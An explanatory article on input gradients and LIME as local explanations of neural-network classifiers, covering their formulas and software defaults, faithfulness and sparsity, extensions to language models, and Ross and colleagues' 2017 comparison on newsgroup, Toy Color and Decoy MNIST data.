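# Input gradients and LIME as explanations of neural networks: agreement, sparsity and the judgement of learned associations

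## What a local explanation of a prediction is

Input gradients and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are two methods for explaining why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Both work on classifiers, which are models that sort inputs such as documents or photographs into classes. They score each part of an input, such as a word or an image patch, by how far it counted for or against a class. People use them mainly on neural networks, which compute predictions from so many learned numbers that a person can learn almost nothing by reading them. A local explanation describes why a model gave one output for one input. A global explanation covers the whole model, for instance by showing how it relates words to each other, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) explain in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of methods for networks that process text.

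Input gradients and LIME compute their scores differently. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) compares them on the same networks. The comparison is easiest to follow for the paper's text classifier, where each score belongs to a word and anyone can judge whether that word should affect the prediction.

### The newsgroup classifier

The network takes a message from Usenet, a system of online discussion groups, and outputs the probability that it came from alt.atheism and the probability that it came from soc.religion.christian. The messages belong to a collection called 20 Newsgroups. According to the UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999), the collection holds a thousand messages from each of twenty groups, and about 4 per cent of the messages went to more than one group.

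These are complete, ordinary postings. They have header lines with the sender's address, subject and organisation, passages quoted from earlier messages, and often a signature. One that Ross and colleagues reprint has the subject line "Re: Genocide is Caused by Atheism". Its writer adds two sentences arguing that a person can greatly respect Jesus and still be an atheist. The rest is header, quotation and signature, and the writer's university e-mail address appears four times.

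A network computes with numbers, so each post must first be converted to a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Ross and colleagues used 5,000 numbers per post, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary. By default, scikit-learn's *TfidfVectorizer*, a common tool for this step, counts any run of two or more letters or digits as a word and treats punctuation as a gap. So "13" is a word, and an address that ends in cco.caltech.edu supplies "cco", "caltech" and "edu". If the user caps the size of the vocabulary, the tool keeps the terms that occur most often in the collection. The vector does not record the order of the words or their position in the post, so it does not show that "edu" came from the header and "church" from the argument.

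The number in each slot is a TF-IDF score, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency. It rises with the number of times a word occurs in the post and falls with the number of posts that contain the word, so that words found everywhere count for less. The default formula in scikit-learn's *TfidfTransformer*, for a word t in a document d, is

tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × idf(t), where idf(t) = ln[(1 + n) / (1 + df(t))] + 1.

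Here tf(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in d, n is the number of documents, and df(t) is the number of documents that contain t. The tool rescales each document's vector to length 1 so that long posts don't get larger scores just for being long. For example, one document in a collection of four is the line "this document is the second document". The word "this" occurs in all four documents, so its idf is ln(5/5) + 1 = 1. "Document" occurs in three and "second" in one, so their idfs are 1.22 and 1.92. Multiplying by the counts in this line gives 1 for "this", 2.45 for "document" and 1.92 for "second". Rescaling the whole vector changes these to 0.28, 0.69 and 0.54.

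A post of a few hundred words fills at most a few hundred of the 5,000 slots, and the rest are zero. Ross and colleagues' network passes this vector through two hidden layers, of 50 and 30 units, and outputs two probabilities. It is 94 per cent accurate.

That figure doesn't show which words the network uses. The two groups are small. Hugging Face lists 799 posts from alt.atheism in one version of the collection, and 997 from soc.religion.christian. The vocabulary is therefore larger than the number of posts to learn from, and many different weightings of the words would fit those posts about equally well. Ross and colleagues point out more generally that classifiers with quite different internal rules can often reach high accuracy on the same data. Finding out which rule a network has learned requires more than a test score.

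### Features, weights and signs

A feature is one element of the input that an explanation scores. Here the features are words, but they can also be pixels, patches of an image or columns of a table. The size of a feature's score is its weight, and the sign shows whether the feature counts for or against the class. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, gives the example of a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as counting for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as counting against it, and a doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu.

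Suppose an explanation of one newsgroup post for the class soc.religion.christian is "church +0.8, friends +0.3, edu −0.5". The numbers are invented, but the words and their signs match what Ross and colleagues found. The plus sign means "church" raises the network's probability for the Christian group in this post. An explanation for alt.atheism would instead list "church −0.8", because with two classes, raising one probability lowers the other.

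The meaning of the 0.8 depends on the method. In LIME's usual output for text, a weight is roughly the change in probability from deleting the word. The April 2016 post *LIME*, by one of LIME's developers, gives an example in which a classifier assigned a message a probability of 0.57 for atheism. Two of its words had weights of 0.14 and 0.12, and deleting both brought the probability close to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. On that scale, 0.8 would be a very large weight for one word. An input gradient is a rate, so a weight of 0.8 means that raising the TF-IDF score of "church" by 0.01 would raise the probability by about 0.008. In their pictures of explained posts, Ross and colleagues shade each word by its weight as a fraction of the heaviest word's, so 0.8 there would mean four-fifths of the top word's weight. Because the raw weights are in different units, comparisons between the two methods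 have to use signs, ranks or proportions.

The entry also applies only to this post. It does not mean that "church" adds 0.8 wherever it occurs, or that four in five posts containing the word are Christian. Ribeiro and colleagues note that features that matter to a model overall may not matter around a particular input, and vice versa.

### Faithful, plausible, sound

A person who objects to "edu −0.5" may think that the explanation is wrong about how the network responds to "edu", that the entry just looks odd, or that the network does respond as the entry indicates but should not.

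Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation describes what the model computes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes uses that depend on it. A developer who relies on an unfaithful explanation to find the cause of a wrong prediction will repair the wrong thing. A lender in the United States who refuses someone a loan must by law state the real principal reasons.

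A tester can check faithfulness by deleting the listed words and looking for a large fall in the probability, or by keeping only the listed words and looking for hardly any fall. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a post contains both "church" and "Christ", and either word would be enough for the network. An explanation that lists only "church" does well when the tester keeps only that word, and badly when she deletes it. Shanklin and colleagues show that tests of these kinds can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Perfect faithfulness is also unrealistic, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

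Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can judge only plausibility by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier works. More realistically, they worry that a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false explanation of how the model reached it.

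The remaining complaint is about the learned association itself, the link between a feature and a class that the network picked up in training. An association is spurious if it holds in the training data but not where people will use the model, and sound if it holds in both. Ross and colleagues call a model "right for the right reasons" only if its rules generalise well and fit what experts know about the problem. They cite a model meant to prioritise care for pneumonia patients, which had learned that asthma lowers the risk of readmission to hospital. The records showed this pattern because patients with asthma had received better care from the start. A faithful explanation of this model would list asthma as counting against readmission. A hospital that acted on the prediction might withhold the better care that had lowered these patients' risk.

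Since networks can learn absurd things, a faithful explanation can look absurd. This is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which is much simpler than a neural network. It multiplies each word's TF-IDF score by a fixed coefficient and adds up the products, plus a constant, so the list of products is a complete and exact explanation of any prediction it makes. Scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* trains one on four of the newsgroups and prints the five words that contribute most, on average, to each group. For alt.atheism the words are "keith", "god", "atheists", "people" and "caltech". Caltech has no particular bearing on atheism, but the classifier picks up the word from e-mail addresses in quoted messages. The post shown as an example quotes a correspondent named Keith who wrote from a Caltech address.

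An explanation of that post with "caltech" near the top would be exactly right about the classifier, but most readers would take it for nonsense. With a neural network, readers also have no list of coefficients to check, so they cannot tell from the explanation alone whether "caltech" is there because the network relies on it or because the explanation method went wrong.

### Why readers want short lists

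The sparsity of an explanation is how few features have a non-zero, or non-negligible, weight in it. Programmers also call a vector sparse when most of its entries are zero, as in a post's TF-IDF vector, but that property of the data doesn't affect how many words an explanation lists. Ribeiro and colleagues count the non-zero weights. If a method rarely produces a weight of exactly zero, someone has to choose a cut-off below which weights are ignored. Ross and colleagues often kept only features with at least 67 per cent of the largest weight, which tended to leave 2 to 5 per cent of the features. A lower cut-off would have made the same explanations look less sparse.

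The argument for short lists of features is that readers can take in only so much. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight. Madsen and colleagues, citing Tim Miller's review of social-science research on explanation, make the related point that people pick out one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number, and that an effective explanation has to be selective in the same way.

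However, if sixty words each change the predicted probability a little, a list of the six with the largest weights may account for only a small part of the prediction. Someone looking for spurious associations could miss one, because the list may leave out a word like "caltech".

### Gradients and perturbations

Two broad families of methods produce these lists. Gradient methods use the network's equations to compute how fast the output would change if each input number changed very slightly. One calculation covers all 5,000 words, including those not in the post. These methods require access to the network's internals.

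Perturbation methods need only the network's outputs. They feed the network altered copies of the input, such as a post with some words deleted, and record how the output changes. LIME, one such method, fits a small linear model to the outputs for many altered copies. *LIME* gives the example "I hate this movie", with copies such as "I hate movie" and "I this movie". If the probability of a negative review drops sharply whenever "hate" is missing, "hate" gets a large weight. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a word's score, while LIME's weights for text describe the effect of removing whole words. These quantities differ when the network is far from linear, so two explanations can disagree about a word without either being wrong.

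## How input gradients and LIME are computed

### The input gradient

Suppose a model f takes an input x made up of D numbers, x_1 to x_D. The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of the output with respect to those numbers:

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x_1, ∂f/∂x_2, …, ∂f/∂x_D).

The entry ∂f/∂x_j is the rate at which the output changes when x_j changes and the other numbers stay as they are. In the newsgroup classifier each x_j is a word's TF-IDF score, so the gradient has 5,000 entries. Ross and colleagues treat it as a first-order description of the network near the input. That means that for a small change δ,

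f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + δ_1 ∂f/∂x_1 + … + δ_D ∂f/∂x_D.

A logistic model, which is a neural network with no hidden layers, is simple enough to work through by hand. It takes the weighted sum s that a linear classifier computes, with coefficients w_j and a constant b, and squeezes it into a probability p:

s = b + w_1 x_1 + … + w_D x_D, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The slope of p with respect to s is p(1 − p), and the slope of s with respect to x_j is w_j. The chain rule multiplies the two:

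∂p/∂x_j = p(1 − p) w_j.

In this invented example, p is the probability that a post comes from soc.religion.christian, b is 0, and the coefficients are 6 for "church", −4 for "edu", 5 for "service" and 0 for every other word. A post has a TF-IDF score of 0.3 for "church" and 0.2 for "edu", and does not contain "service". Then s = 6 × 0.3 − 4 × 0.2 = 1, which gives p = 0.73 and p(1 − p) = 0.197. The gradient is 1.18 for "church", −0.79 for "edu" and 0.98 for "service".

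So "service" has the second-largest weight in the explanation of a post in which it never occurs. The formula contains the word's coefficient but not the word's score, so a score of zero doesn't make the entry zero. The 0.98 is the rate at which the probability would start to rise if the word's score rose from zero. Ross and colleagues also found that their classifier's gradient highlighted words absent from the document that would affect the prediction if added. The entry only approximates the effect of adding the word. With scikit-learn's default rescaling, a new word slightly lowers the scores of the words already in the post, and a gradient with respect to the TF-IDF vector leaves that out.

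Hidden layers add steps to the chain rule calculation. Each hidden unit in Ross and colleagues' network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a given post, some units are active, meaning their output is above zero, and the rest are off. As long as that pattern holds, the network's score is an exactly linear function of the 5,000 inputs. Multiplying the weights along each route from an input through the active units to the score, then adding the products, gives that input's entry in the gradient. Software computes all 5,000 entries in one backward pass, working layer by layer from the output to the input. Changing each input slightly and rerunning the network would take 5,000 extra runs to get approximately the same numbers.

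### Probability, log probability or score

A classifier with several classes computes a score s_k for each class k, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + …).

A programmer can take the gradient of the probability, of its logarithm, or of the score before the softmax. With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between their scores. The s of the logistic model corresponds to that difference, and the three gradients are

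∂p/∂x_j = p(1 − p) w_j,  ∂(log p)/∂x_j = (1 − p) w_j,  ∂s/∂x_j = w_j.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, on the decision boundary, where the two classes are equally probable. If the post also contained strongly Christian words that raised s from 1 to 6, the probability would be 0.9975 and the factor about 0.0025. The gradient for "church" would fall from 1.18 to 0.015, although its coefficient would still be 6. The probability curve is nearly flat there, so a small change in any single word hardly alters the prediction. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be uninformatively small far from the boundary for this reason.

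Taking the logarithm doesn't fix this when the model is confident in the class being explained, because 1 − p also goes to zero. In the example, the log-probability gradient for "church" falls from 1.61 to 0.015, while the gradient of the score stays at 6.

For one post and two classes, the three gradients differ only by a positive factor that all the words share. They give every word the same sign and the same rank, and Ross and colleagues' pictures, which shade each word relative to the heaviest one, would look the same with any of them. The choice starts to matter when someone compares weights across posts. It also matters with three or more classes, where

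∂(log p_k)/∂x_j = ∂s_k/∂x_j − (p_1 ∂s_1/∂x_j + p_2 ∂s_2/∂x_j + …).

A word that raises every class's score by the same amount has a positive weight in the gradient of s_k but zero weight in the gradient of log p_k, because the probabilities don't change. The probability and log probability are therefore suited to explaining why the model chose this class over the others, which is usually what a reader wants to know.

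Ross and colleagues show the gradient of the probability in many of their pictures. During training, they penalise a network for relying on features that an annotator has marked as irrelevant. They found that log probabilities worked best for this penalty, and they sum these over all the classes before differentiating. In the two-class logistic model, the derivative of that sum is (1 − 2p) w_j. At p = 0.9975 this is almost exactly −w_j, so it doesn't fade as the model becomes more confident. But its sign is the reverse of what a reader would expect, and it is zero on the boundary. That does no harm in a penalty, which squares the gradient, but this gradient would be a poor choice for listing words for and against a class.

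### Gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients

Several explanation methods start from the input gradient and change it. Gradient times input multiplies each entry by the value of the feature:

x_j × ∂f/∂x_j.

For the probability in the example, this gives 0.35 for "church", −0.16 for "edu" and 0 for "service". Every absent word gets 0 because its TF-IDF score is zero. The product estimates how far the output would fall if the word's TF-IDF score went to zero, and the estimate is exact for a linear function. For the score s, the products are 1.8 and −0.8, which add up to s. For the probability, the estimate is only approximate, since setting the TF-IDF score of "church" to zero would lower the probability by 0.42, from 0.73 to 0.31, rather than by 0.35.

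SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [∇f(x + ε_1) + … + ∇f(x + ε_n)].

Each ε_i is a vector of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation that the user picks. The method averages gradients because a network built from on-off units can have a quite different gradient a short distance away, where other units are active. It suits photographs better than word counts. A photograph with added noise is a grainy photograph, but adding noise to a TF-IDF vector produces a vector that no document has, because thousands of words that the post doesn't contain get small scores, some of them negative.

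Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight line. The line starts at a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and ends at x. The score of feature j is

IG_j(x) = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_j dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

Software approximates the integral by averaging gradients, one computed at each of a number of steps. With an empty post as the baseline, where p = 0.5, the method gives 0.42 for "church" and −0.18 for "edu" in the example. Before rounding, these add up to 0.23, the difference between the model's output for the post and for the baseline. The values add up to this difference for any differentiable network, apart from the approximation error.

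Averaging along the line also compensates for the shrinking gradient. For the post with p = 0.9975, gradient times input gives "church" a score of 0.004, while Integrated Gradients gives it 0.15, because the line starts at p = 0.5, where the curve is steep.

The result depends on the baseline, and language models have no obvious one. These models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Explanation software takes the gradient with respect to those numbers and adds up the results for each token. A TF-IDF score of zero represents a missing word, but an embedding of all zeros need not represent missing text. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, compared several baselines for models that search a collection of documents. Replacing every ordinary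 token with the model's token for an unknown word did significantly better than the alternatives. To check any method with the adding-up property, they also suggest dividing the sum of the scores by the real difference in output. A ratio far from 1 means that the approximation was too rough.

### The objective that LIME minimises

LIME does not differentiate the network at all. It describes the input with a second, simpler set of features that a person can read, and each of them is either on or off. For a post with d distinct words this is a vector z of d ones and zeros. A one means that the word is present, so the original post is a vector of ones. The surrogate is a linear function of z,

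g(z) = β_0 + β_1 z_1 + … + β_d z_d,

and the numbers β_1 to β_d are the weights that the reader sees. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the surrogate that makes the following total as small as possible:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

The term L measures how badly the surrogate matches the network on altered copies of the input. It is a weighted squared error,

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

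where the sum runs over the copies, f(z) is the network's probability for the copy described by z, and π(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original. In the paper π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the influence of a copy falls off with distance.

The term Ω penalises the surrogate's complexity. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero if at most K weights are non-zero and to infinity otherwise, which limits the explanation to K features. They also allow other surrogates, such as decision trees, where Ω could be the depth of the tree.

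Finding the exact minimum would require trying every possible set of K words. A post with 150 distinct words has about 14 billion sets of six. LIME therefore uses an approximate method to choose the words and then fits their weights.

### LIME for text, step by step

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes the procedure as the software implements it. The documentation of lime, the Python package from LIME's developers, lists the default settings. The package's code, which uithub reproduces, departs from the 2016 paper in a few places.

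LIME first lists the distinct words in the post. By default, it treats a repeated word as one feature, so four copies of a university address produce only one "edu" feature.

For each altered copy, LIME draws a whole number m uniformly at random from 1 to d. It then picks m of the d words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. If m equals d, the copy is empty. On average, a copy loses about half of its vocabulary. The default is 5,000 samples, of which the first is the untouched post and the other 4,999 are altered copies.

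The network then classifies every copy. Because the copies are text, each one goes through the whole pipeline again, including the TF-IDF step. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that deleting many words raises the scores of those that remain, sometimes by a lot, because the tool rescales each vector to length 1. A copy that consists of "church" and two other words has a far higher score for "church" than the original post.

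Next come the sample weights. LIME computes the cosine distance between a copy's vector of ones and zeros and the original's vector of ones. With m of d words deleted this distance is 1 − √(1 − m/d). The default weight is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − m/d))² / (2 × 0.25²)).

A copy missing a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one missing half gets 0.50, and one missing nine-tenths gets 0.02. The weight depends only on the number of deleted words, so a copy without "church" gets the same weight as a copy without "the", although the two may mean quite different things.

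The code uses a different form of this formula. It multiplies the distances by 100, so the documentation gives a kernel width of 25 instead of 0.25, and it takes the square root of the paper's exponential, which puts the 2 in the denominator. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. In one of their experiments, the weight of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

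The package departs most from the paper in how it chooses the K words. Ribeiro and colleagues use the Lasso, a form of least squares that adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. Under a heavy penalty, every weight is zero. As the penalty is reduced, words enter the model, and LIME stops before there are more than K. It then discards the Lasso's weights, which the penalty has pulled towards zero, and refits the chosen words by weighted least squares.

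The package offers the Lasso as an option but doesn't use it by default. If the user asks for six words or fewer, the code adds words one at a time, each time choosing the word that most improves the fit. If the user asks for more, it fits all d words at once and keeps the K with the largest absolute weights. Since K is 10 by default, the code uses this second procedure unless the user changes the settings. The final fit also differs slightly from the paper's because it uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. Mardaoui and Garreau argue that the penalty makes little difference with 5,000 samples and a few dozen distinct words, because the squared error far outweighs it.

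The fit can be worked out by hand for the logistic model above if only "church" and "edu" can be deleted, the other scores stay fixed, and the four possible copies count equally. The probabilities are 0.73 with both words, 0.86 with "church" alone, 0.31 with "edu" alone and 0.50 with neither. Adding "church" raises the probability by 0.42 when "edu" is present and by 0.36 when it isn't. Because the copies count equally, least squares averages the two increases, which gives "church" a weight of 0.39. The same calculation gives "edu" a weight of −0.16. "Service" gets no weight because no copy contains it.

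Along with the weights, the package returns the surrogate's prediction for the original post and the weighted R², which measures how well the surrogate fits the network's outputs on the copies. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend showing users such a measure, since a network that is strongly non-linear even near the input may have no faithful linear explanation. The copies are random, so the weights vary slightly between runs unless the user fixes the random seed.

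All of this treats a post as an unordered set of words. For a model that uses word order, the package has a setting that treats each occurrence of a word as a separate feature and replaces removed words with a placeholder instead of closing the gap.

### Tables and images

LIME can remove a word from a text by deleting it, but a column of a table always has some value. The table version therefore needs the training data, or at least summary statistics of it, to generate replacement values. By default it divides each numerical column into quartiles, four ranges that each hold about a quarter of the training rows. To make an altered row, it randomly picks a range for each column, weighted by how common the range is in the training data, and then draws a value from that range. The on-off feature is 1 if the new value falls in the same range as the original. An explanation might include "age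 between 37 and 48: +0.12", which compares being in that range with being anywhere else. It doesn't show whether the prediction would rise or fall as age increases within the range.

With four equally common ranges, an altered row matches the original on only about a quarter of its numerical columns. LIME draws these rows from the whole spread of the data, so only the sample weights keep the explanation local. If a user turns the ranges off, LIME draws values from a normal distribution, centred by default on the column's average in the training data. The package also has a setting that centres it on the row being explained.

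For images, the features are superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels found by a standard segmentation algorithm. Ribeiro and colleagues grey out the patches that are switched off, while the LIME code by default fills each one with its own average colour. Filling a patch this way can leave much of its information in place, because a patch of clear sky filled with its average colour still looks like sky.

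The image version of LIME switches each superpixel on or off with equal probability, although the documentation describes it as drawing from a normal distribution, in the same words it uses for tables. This gives a different spread of copies from the text version. In an image with 50 superpixels, about 95 per cent of the copies have between 18 and 32 switched off, and copies with only one or two switched off practically never occur.

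The package's default settings for the three versions are as follows.

| | Text | Table | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | a distinct word | a column's range or category | a superpixel |
| Alteration | delete every occurrence | draw a new value | fill with average colour |
| Distance | cosine, times 100 | Euclidean | cosine |
| Kernel width | 25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 0.25 |
| Samples | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
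| Most features kept | 10 | 10 | 100,000 (in practice, all) |

The choice of features also limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tone covers the whole picture, so no list of superpixels can show what the model responds to.

### What each method needs

Computing a useful input gradient requires access to the model's internals, software that can differentiate through every step from input to output, and a model with useful derivatives. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees. Its output changes in jumps and is flat in between, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. LIME uses only the model's outputs, so it works on a random forest as well as on a neural network.

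LIME usually takes more computation than a gradient because it runs the network many more times. A gradient takes one run and one backward pass, which usually requires about twice as much computation as a run. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients multiply that by the number of noisy copies or steps. LIME's default for text is 5,000 runs per post, so explaining all 1,796 posts in the two newsgroups would take about nine million runs, compared with 1,796 backward passes for gradients. However, LIME can reuse its runs to explain several classes, while a gradient needs a new backward pass for each class. The difference may not matter to someone who wants a single explanation of a small model. Ribeiro and colleagues report that LIME took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes for a large image network.

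Randl and colleagues argue that methods based on a model's internals are preferable when possible, because their explanations come directly from the model's computation, whereas methods like LIME derive theirs statistically from inputs and outputs. In their own system, they used Integrated Gradients for the part that searches for documents. Because the designs of language models vary so much, they chose a method that uses only inputs and outputs for the models that write the answers, even though they had the weights of all three.

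### Language models behind an interface

Many language models in 2025 and 2026 are available only through a company's API, which accepts text and returns a response. Picov and Goru (2026) note in *RoPE-LIME* that gradients cannot be computed through such an interface, so the main way to explain these models is to alter the input. Gradients can still be computed for models with published weights, such as the versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma that Randl and colleagues studied.

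LIME was designed for classifiers and can't be applied directly to a chatbot, because its surrogate needs a number to predict and a chatbot returns text. In 2025 Dehghani and colleagues proposed gSMILE, which sends each altered prompt to the model, collects a new response, and uses a measure of the distance between texts as that number. Picov and Goru object that this requires a paid query for every altered prompt. They add that the measurements are noisy, since a small change to a prompt can produce a very different response.

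The alternative is to hold the original response fixed and measure how probable it would be after an altered prompt. Randl and colleagues do this with open models. They cite ContextCite, an extension of LIME that fits a linear surrogate to find which parts of a supplied text a response drew on. The method requires the probability that the model assigns to each token of a given response, which an interface that returns only text doesn't provide.

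Picov and Goru avoid this problem with a second model. They query the closed model once and keep its response. They then give a small open model altered versions of the prompt, each followed by that response, and compute the response's probability under that model. As in LIME, they give less weight to samples further from the original prompt and fit a linear model. Finally, they divide the absolute value of each coefficient by the sum of the absolute values, so the scores rank the parts of the prompt but don't show whether each part made the response more or less likely.

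They compared this with gSMILE on 50 general-knowledge questions in which they had marked the five most influential words by hand. The closed model was gpt-4o-mini and the open one was Qwen-8B. On a ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5, their method averaged 0.56 and gSMILE 0.43, so neither matched the marked words well. The comparison also can't show that the scores are right about gpt-4o-mini. Agreement with the hand-marked words tests only plausibility, meaning whether the scores match what people found influential, and the scores themselves describe how Qwen-8B connects the prompt with the response. If gpt-4o-mini relied on a different part of the prompt, the method could not detect it.

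Another change is to use larger features. Deleting single tokens from a prompt often breaks its grammar, so *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) deletes whole sentences when it compares LIME with a new method. Larger features also reduce the number of queries. Five documents can be present or absent in only 32 combinations, so Randl and colleagues can try all of them, while a post with 150 distinct words has too many to run. However, larger features give a coarser explanation, which may identify the sentence that mattered but not the word in it.

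*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps words as the features but replaces the removed words instead of leaving gaps. In the paper's example, ordinary LIME might cut "The movie was bad" to "movie bad", which is unlike the sentences that the classifier saw in training. LIME-LLM keeps the pattern of ones and zeros, but a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes new words into the gaps and leaves the other words unchanged. The method uses 20 copies per text. In half of them, the new words are meant to preserve the predicted class, and in the other half they are meant to push the text towards a different class. In tests on classifiers built from BERT, an older open language model, LIME-LLM's scores agreed better than ordinary LIME's with the words that human annotators had marked.

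Filling the gaps changes what a weight means. In ordinary LIME, the weight of "bad" is based on comparing the text with and without the word. In LIME-LLM, it is based on comparing "bad" with whatever the language model wrote in its place, which might be "dull" in one copy and "wonderful" in another. LIME-LLM is also more likely to remove words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, so the copies depend in part on a prior guess about what the classifier uses. Such a guess could miss an unexpected association like the one between "edu" and atheism.

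## The 2017 comparison on four datasets

Ross and colleagues compared input gradients with LIME because they wanted to use gradients in their training penalty on irrelevant features. That penalty needs explanations of the training examples at every step, and LIME is too slow for this. Gradients are fast enough, but they are only useful if they explain predictions about as well as LIME does. The comparison was a fairly brief check of whether they do. In the slides for their August 2017 conference talk, they put it on a backup slide after the summary.

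### The networks and the pictures

The 2017 comparison used a separately trained network for each of four datasets, all with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. With 5,000 inputs, the newsgroup network has about 250,000 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), and the other three have fewer. Inception, an image network that people often explain with LIME, has about 23 million, as Garreau and von Luxburg note in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020).

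The comparison consists of pictures, so it matters how Ross and colleagues drew them. For the smallest images, they put a dot on a pixel if at least one of its gradient entries reached their usual cut-off of 67 per cent of the largest entry. In the caption they call these the top 33 per cent of entries, which is a different rule. The images have 75 inputs, so the top third would be 25 entries, but the cut-off usually selects about four at most. For LIME, they marked the six features with the largest weights.

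In the newsgroup pictures, blue and orange show the sign of a word's weight. Shading is relative to the heaviest word, which always gets the full colour, so a little of the agreement between the two methods is automatic. If both rank "church" first, its shade will match exactly, however different the raw weights are.

### Toy Color

Toy Color is an artificial dataset of 5×5-pixel images. Each pixel is one of four colours, stored as red, green and blue values, so each image has 75 inputs. In class 1, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ in colour. In class 2, neither condition holds. A network can therefore classify every image correctly by checking only the corners or only those three pixels, and the other 18 pixels are irrelevant.

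Ross and colleagues show explanations of nine predictions, in which both methods picked out the corner pixels. The network learned the corner rule each time they retrained it from a new random start. They suggest that the top-row rule may be harder to learn, because three pixels can differ in 24 ways while four corners can match in four.

This dataset is useful because part of the right answer is known in advance. An explanation of an accurate network would be wrong if it highlighted the other 18 pixels. The match is unlikely to be chance, since six features picked at random from the 75 would include only about one from a corner. Across 1,000 test images, nearly all the large gradient entries were in the corners or the middle of the top row, including in networks that Ross and colleagues had pushed from one rule towards the other. They don't report a similar count for LIME.

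But this is an easy test. The images contain nothing useful except two simple rules. Changing a corner's colour slightly and replacing it completely both affect whether the corners match, so methods that measure these different kinds of change are unlikely to disagree.

Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, had somewhat messier results with the same images. They used gradients to steer networks away from one rule or the other. The networks mostly switched to the other rule as intended, but for some images the explanations missed that rule or showed only part of it. The fault could be in the gradients or in what those networks had learned.

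### 20 Newsgroups

In the paper's main example for the newsgroup classifier, which is 94 per cent accurate, the gradient marked every word that LIME marked, with the same sign and a similar weight. It also marked other words, including some that do not occur in the post. The methods agreed on both obvious words, such as "church", and odd ones, such as "edu".

An appendix adds two longer posts: the reply about genocide and atheism, and a Catholic writer's defence of the immaculate conception. Ross and colleagues write in the caption that LIME and input gradients "never disagree", but that gradients may give a fuller picture of the network.

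The result that the two methods "never disagree" is weaker than it sounds, because they can contradict each other only about a word that both mark, and LIME marked few words in these posts. If LIME marks six of the forty words that the gradient marks, only six signs can be compared. Six matching signs would still be some evidence of agreement, since coin flips would produce them only once in 64 tries. A chance match is more likely than that if most of the heavily weighted words in a post favour the predicted class, as one would expect when the network is confident.

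The claim about similar weights is harder to assess. Ross and colleagues give no number for it, so a reader has to compare shades of blue and orange. A word at 0.5 of the maximum in one picture and 0.7 in the other would probably look similar in both.

### Decoy MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. On the ordinary version, the network was 98 per cent accurate on the training images and 96 per cent accurate on the test images. Ross and colleagues then made a version with a trap. They added a grey square, four pixels on each side, to a randomly chosen corner of every image. In the training images its shade depended on the digit y:

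shade = 255 − 25y.

On this scale 0 is black and 255 is white, so a 3 came with a light grey square (180) and a 7 with a dark grey one (80). In the test images the square's shade was random.

Training accuracy rose to 99.6 per cent and test accuracy fell to 55 per cent. This gap is enough to show, without either explanation method, that the network relied on the squares. The network also made some use of the digits, since guessing among ten digits would give about 10 per cent. The square is harder to use as a shortcut than it may seem, because it can appear in four positions as well as ten shades.

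In the paper's example, the network classified a 7 as a 3. Both methods highlighted the square in the corner, so a person looking at either explanation could have found the problem.

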